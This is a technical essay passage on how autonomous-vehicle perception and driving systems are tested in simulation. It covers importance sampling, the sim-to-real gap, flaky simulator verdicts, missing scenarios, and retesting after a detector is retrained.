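Importance sampling, which runs the dangerous cases more often and then corrects for it, can reduce the number of runs needed much further. Suppose only 1% of the van encounters are hard and the car never crashes in the rest. An allowed crash rate of one in 1,000 encounters overall is then one in ten hard encounters, so 30 hard runs without a crash are enough, instead of 3,000 ordinary runs.

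Nearly all of that saving comes from the assumption about the easy encounters. If the car crashed in 0.1% of them, those crashes would use up almost the entire allowance, and a test of 30 hard runs would include no easy encounters. Physics can justify the assumption for braking, since a car with 40 metres to spare can stop even after several missed frames. The assumption is harder to justify for perception, because a pedestrian in dark clothes 40 metres ahead may be hard to detect even though the car has room to stop.

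Another method combines a few real drives with many simulated ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, recreated real drives in one of NVIDIA's simulators and calculated

estimate = average of (real − β × simulated) over the paired drives + β × average simulated result over extra drives

where β is a weight that depends on how closely the two kinds of result agree. For example, suppose cars came within 10.6 metres of another vehicle on average in the real drives and 10.4 metres in their simulated copies, but 9.4 metres in the extra simulated drives. The real drives apparently had more room than usual. With β = 1, the estimate becomes 0.2 + 9.4, or 9.6 metres. A constant error in the simulator cancels out.

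At intersections, the real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 781 extra simulated drives, 138 real drives gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone. The benefit depends on that correlation. For a walking robot whose simulated and real results had a correlation of only 0.07, the method barely reduced the number of real tests needed.

Luo and colleagues estimated average distances and lane positions, not crash rates. If none of the 138 real drives contains a crash, those drives cannot show whether simulated crashes predict real ones. The method also assumes the drives are an unbiased sample, but testers often record interesting cases on purpose.

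### From a simulated image to a verdict

If a simulator is easier than real driving, a car that would crash on the road can pass the test. If it is harder, or if its sensor data is unlike the perception model's training data, engineers can spend time on failures that would not happen on the road.

The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of this reality gap. It sorts their measures into four groups: sensor data or perception output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 34 studies measured safety outcomes, while 107 compared sensor data or perception output and 96 compared driving behaviour. Sixty-one studies used measures from at least two groups, and three used all four.

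The survey treats the gap as a chain of effects. A difference in the image may change how the car drives, which may change whether it passes the test, and each step needs its own evidence. A more realistic image may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car barely has room to stop. Matching images are therefore not enough to show that the car behaves the same way in a closed loop. The survey could not determine how many of the 235 studies had traced the effects from the image through to the test result.

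### Small cars and their simulated copies

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16-scale car around an 11-metre track and simulated both the car and the track. Three steering networks each drove 50 normal laps in both settings. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the cars' positions in the lane differed. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have suggested that the simulator was accurate.

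They then disturbed the camera images with fog, blur, noise and other effects, in 285 combinations of network, effect and strength. The result was equally severe in simulation and on the physical car in 58% of the combinations, worse on the car in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 combinations that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. But when they altered images specifically to mislead the network, the result was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 cases and never worse on the car.

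These figures probably overstate the simulator's effect. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks on simulated and real images, so each comparison involved two different networks. They also ran each combination only once per setting, so the gap includes ordinary variation between laps.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same driving software in every setting. They tested a small car in full simulation, on a real track, and in "mixed reality", in which the real car drives and a computer inserts virtual objects into its real sensor data. These are the cases in which simulation and reality disagreed:

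| Driving system | Setting | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real track | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, lidar | familiar room, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, camera | familiar room, the same obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, camera | unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

No setting produced a failure with easier obstacles or with the modular system in the unfamiliar room. The end-to-end network may have failed on simulated images because it had learned from real images of the familiar room. The real background in the unfamiliar room was new to the network, a difficulty the simulation did not reproduce.

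Errors came from the car's motion as well as from perception. At the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were 45% tighter. The samples are small, and neither study tested a full-size car in traffic.

### Reconstructed scenes and real drives

Simulators that reconstruct recorded streets have narrowed the visual gap. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested the driving model UniAD by having it plan paths from real images and from simulated versions of the same scenes. Its average path error was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 on the paper's reconstructions and 0.94 to 1.15 with three other simulators, though errors in individual scenes could still differ when the averages are similar. These errors were measured open loop. The paper also reports closed-loop scores, but includes no real drive for comparison.

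Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Cam2Sim* with a full-size Volkswagen. A camera-based network steered the car at 20 km/h along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich. They then rebuilt the street in CARLA and ran the network both on CARLA's ordinary images and on images reconstructed from the recording.

| | Real street | Reconstructed images | Ordinary CARLA images |
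|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Share of path outside the real driving corridor | 0% | 67% | not reported |

In this case, better images changed the test result. With ordinary images, an engineer would have rejected a network that could drive the street. Even with the better images, the simulated car spent two thirds of its path outside the corridor the real car had used, by about half a metre on average, which could matter when passing a parked van.

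The real car never failed in this experiment, so a simulator in which every car passed would have matched the real results equally well. The experiment shows that reconstruction can remove a false alarm, but not that it can reproduce a real failure. The rebuilt street also contained no moving traffic or pedestrians.

Test scenarios are difficult to reconstruct from recorded drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes reconstructed scenes as faithful within the recorded corridor but poor at capturing natural pedestrian movement. A car that swerves further than the recorded one leaves the area where the images are most reliable. *FlowSim* adds that the images must produce the same internal features in the driving network as real sensor data would, which nobody can check by looking at them.

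### Different verdicts on the same scenario

The same simulated test can also give different results when it is repeated. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated randomly generated tests in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others, depending on the combination and the requirement. In one CARLA scene, the car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second. In another, it left the road for no apparent reason and crashed into a building.

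Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially inconsistent in CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), one cause of inconsistency is concurrency, where several parts of the program run at once and their timing can vary between runs.

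Scenario tests can give different verdicts when the same software is run twice, which makes it hard to compare two perception models. If 100 scenarios in a set of 1,000 each have an equal chance of passing or failing, about 50 verdicts will differ between two runs. An engineer who retrained the detector between the runs might mistake those differences for an effect of the retraining.

Repeating each test solves much of the problem. A scenario that causes a crash in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of passing once, but a 3% chance of passing ten times in a row. When Amini and colleagues repeated each test and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. *SimFusion* (2026), which searches for failures using both detailed simulators and ones that take less compute, also reruns scenarios when the outcomes are inconsistent.

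Some variation between runs of the same scenario is realistic, since a real car doesn't repeat a drive exactly either. Even a perfectly repeatable simulator could make the same error every time. The tester should therefore report the share of runs that end in a crash for each scenario, rather than a single pass or fail, and find out whether the variation comes from the driving or from the simulator's software.

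*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in more than one simulator and placing more trust in results that agree. This should expose faults specific to one simulator. But if two simulators both leave out tyre spray, their results could agree and still wrongly show that a car is safe in the rain.

### Scenarios missing from the list

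Scenario tests can't show that a system is safe in situations the tester left out, however many runs it passes. Salay and colleagues suggested drawing scenarios from a list that accounts for nearly all reported crashes by human drivers. Such a list includes the mistakes people make when they are tired, drunk or distracted, but it leaves out situations that people handle easily and software may not. For example, human drivers seldom lose track of the front half of a bus when the rear half hides it, so a tester working from crash records would have little reason to include an articulated bus like the one a Cruise car hit.

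Frame-level tests have the same weakness, because a dataset can also omit the bus. Testing on public roads doesn't require a list of situations, but the car may have to drive for a very long time before it encounters this one.

Developers can estimate how often their cars will have a new kind of encounter. Under the Good–Turing rule from statistics, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by all encounters so far. If a fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters and 20 kinds appeared only once, the chance is about one in 5,000. At one encounter an hour, the cars would have a new kind about every 5,000 hours. To keep injuries from new kinds of encounter below one per million hours, fewer than one in 200 of those encounters could lead to an injury.

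The estimate depends on how engineers sort encounters into kinds. "Pedestrian crossing at dusk" may look familiar to the person maintaining the list of kinds but still include clothing that the detector has never had to detect against a dark background.

### Hidden faults and failures without a clear cause

A car can pass a scenario test because its planner happened to compensate for a perception fault. Suppose the detector loses a pedestrian for more than a second in 10% of approaches, but only 5% of those gaps come at a moment when they cause a crash. The crash probability is then 0.5% per run, so the car has a 61% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash, even though about ten of those runs would contain a long gap. A tester who recorded only whether the car passed would probably approve it, but would probably find the fault by also recording the object list. If a later planner drove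 faster past parked vans, more of those gaps could cause crashes.

When a run fails, the tester must still find out which component to repair. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this on their small physical car by bypassing its perception and giving the planner the true obstacle positions from motion capture. The modular car had failed in 4 of 8 real runs, but it failed in none with the true positions. Perception therefore caused the failures, which the simulation had hidden.

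The method needs accurate positions for every obstacle, which a tester can get on a track but rarely on a public road. It also needs a boundary between perception and planning, so the researchers could not apply it to their end-to-end system. For such systems, the survey suggests changing the input in controlled ways and measuring how the driving changes.

Some failures have no single cause. In the heavy-rain version of the van scenario, the car would have avoided the collision either by detecting the pedestrian in the first two frames or by driving at 45 km/h instead of 50. The test cannot show which team should make the change.

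### Retrained perception models

Under the 3/n rule, evidence about one system does not automatically carry over to its successor. If a developer retrained the detector every six weeks and wanted 390,000 new driving hours each time, it would need about 390 cars driving day and night. A full rerun in simulation is limited by computing power instead of fleet size.

Rerunning every scenario after each update would often be wasteful. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that determine which results an update affects. One possible method is an open-loop test, which runs the new detector on sensor data saved from earlier drives. If the planner would have issued the same commands at the same times throughout a drive, the old result still holds. Otherwise the tester has to rerun that scenario in closed loop.

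Retraining can also weaken a test that the developer repeats. If engineers add the failed scenarios to the training data, the next model may pass them without handling similar ones any better. The survey therefore recommends keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train or calibrate both the driving system and the simulator.

### Objections to simulation and objections to system-level testing

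The reality gap and verdicts that change because of the simulator's software are objections only to simulation. Mixed-reality testing supports this distinction because it also tested the whole vehicle, and it reproduced the real failures that full simulation had missed. The other objections apply to system-level testing in general, although how much they matter in practice depends on where the test takes place.

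| Objection | Simulation | Test track | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes are rare | more computers can supply the runs | too few runs | only a very large fleet drives enough |
| The test differs from real driving | applies to sensors, traffic and vehicle | applies to dummies and staged traffic | does not apply within the area driven |
| Scenarios are missing | applies | applies | rare ones may not occur |
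| The verdict does not identify the faulty component | true positions are available | true positions need extra equipment | true positions are rarely available |
| Retraining makes results out of date | reruns are cheap | reruns are slow | new mileage takes months or years |

Simulation can produce rare situations on demand but introduces a reality gap, while real driving avoids that gap but seldom produces those situations. Before launch, a developer therefore needs evidence from outside the scenario runs that simulated sensors lead to the same driving as real ones, that the exposure estimates are right, and that the cases treated as easy are also easy for the perception model. Much of the evidence on the last point can come from scoring a detector on recorded sensor data, which is a frame-level or sequence-level test.
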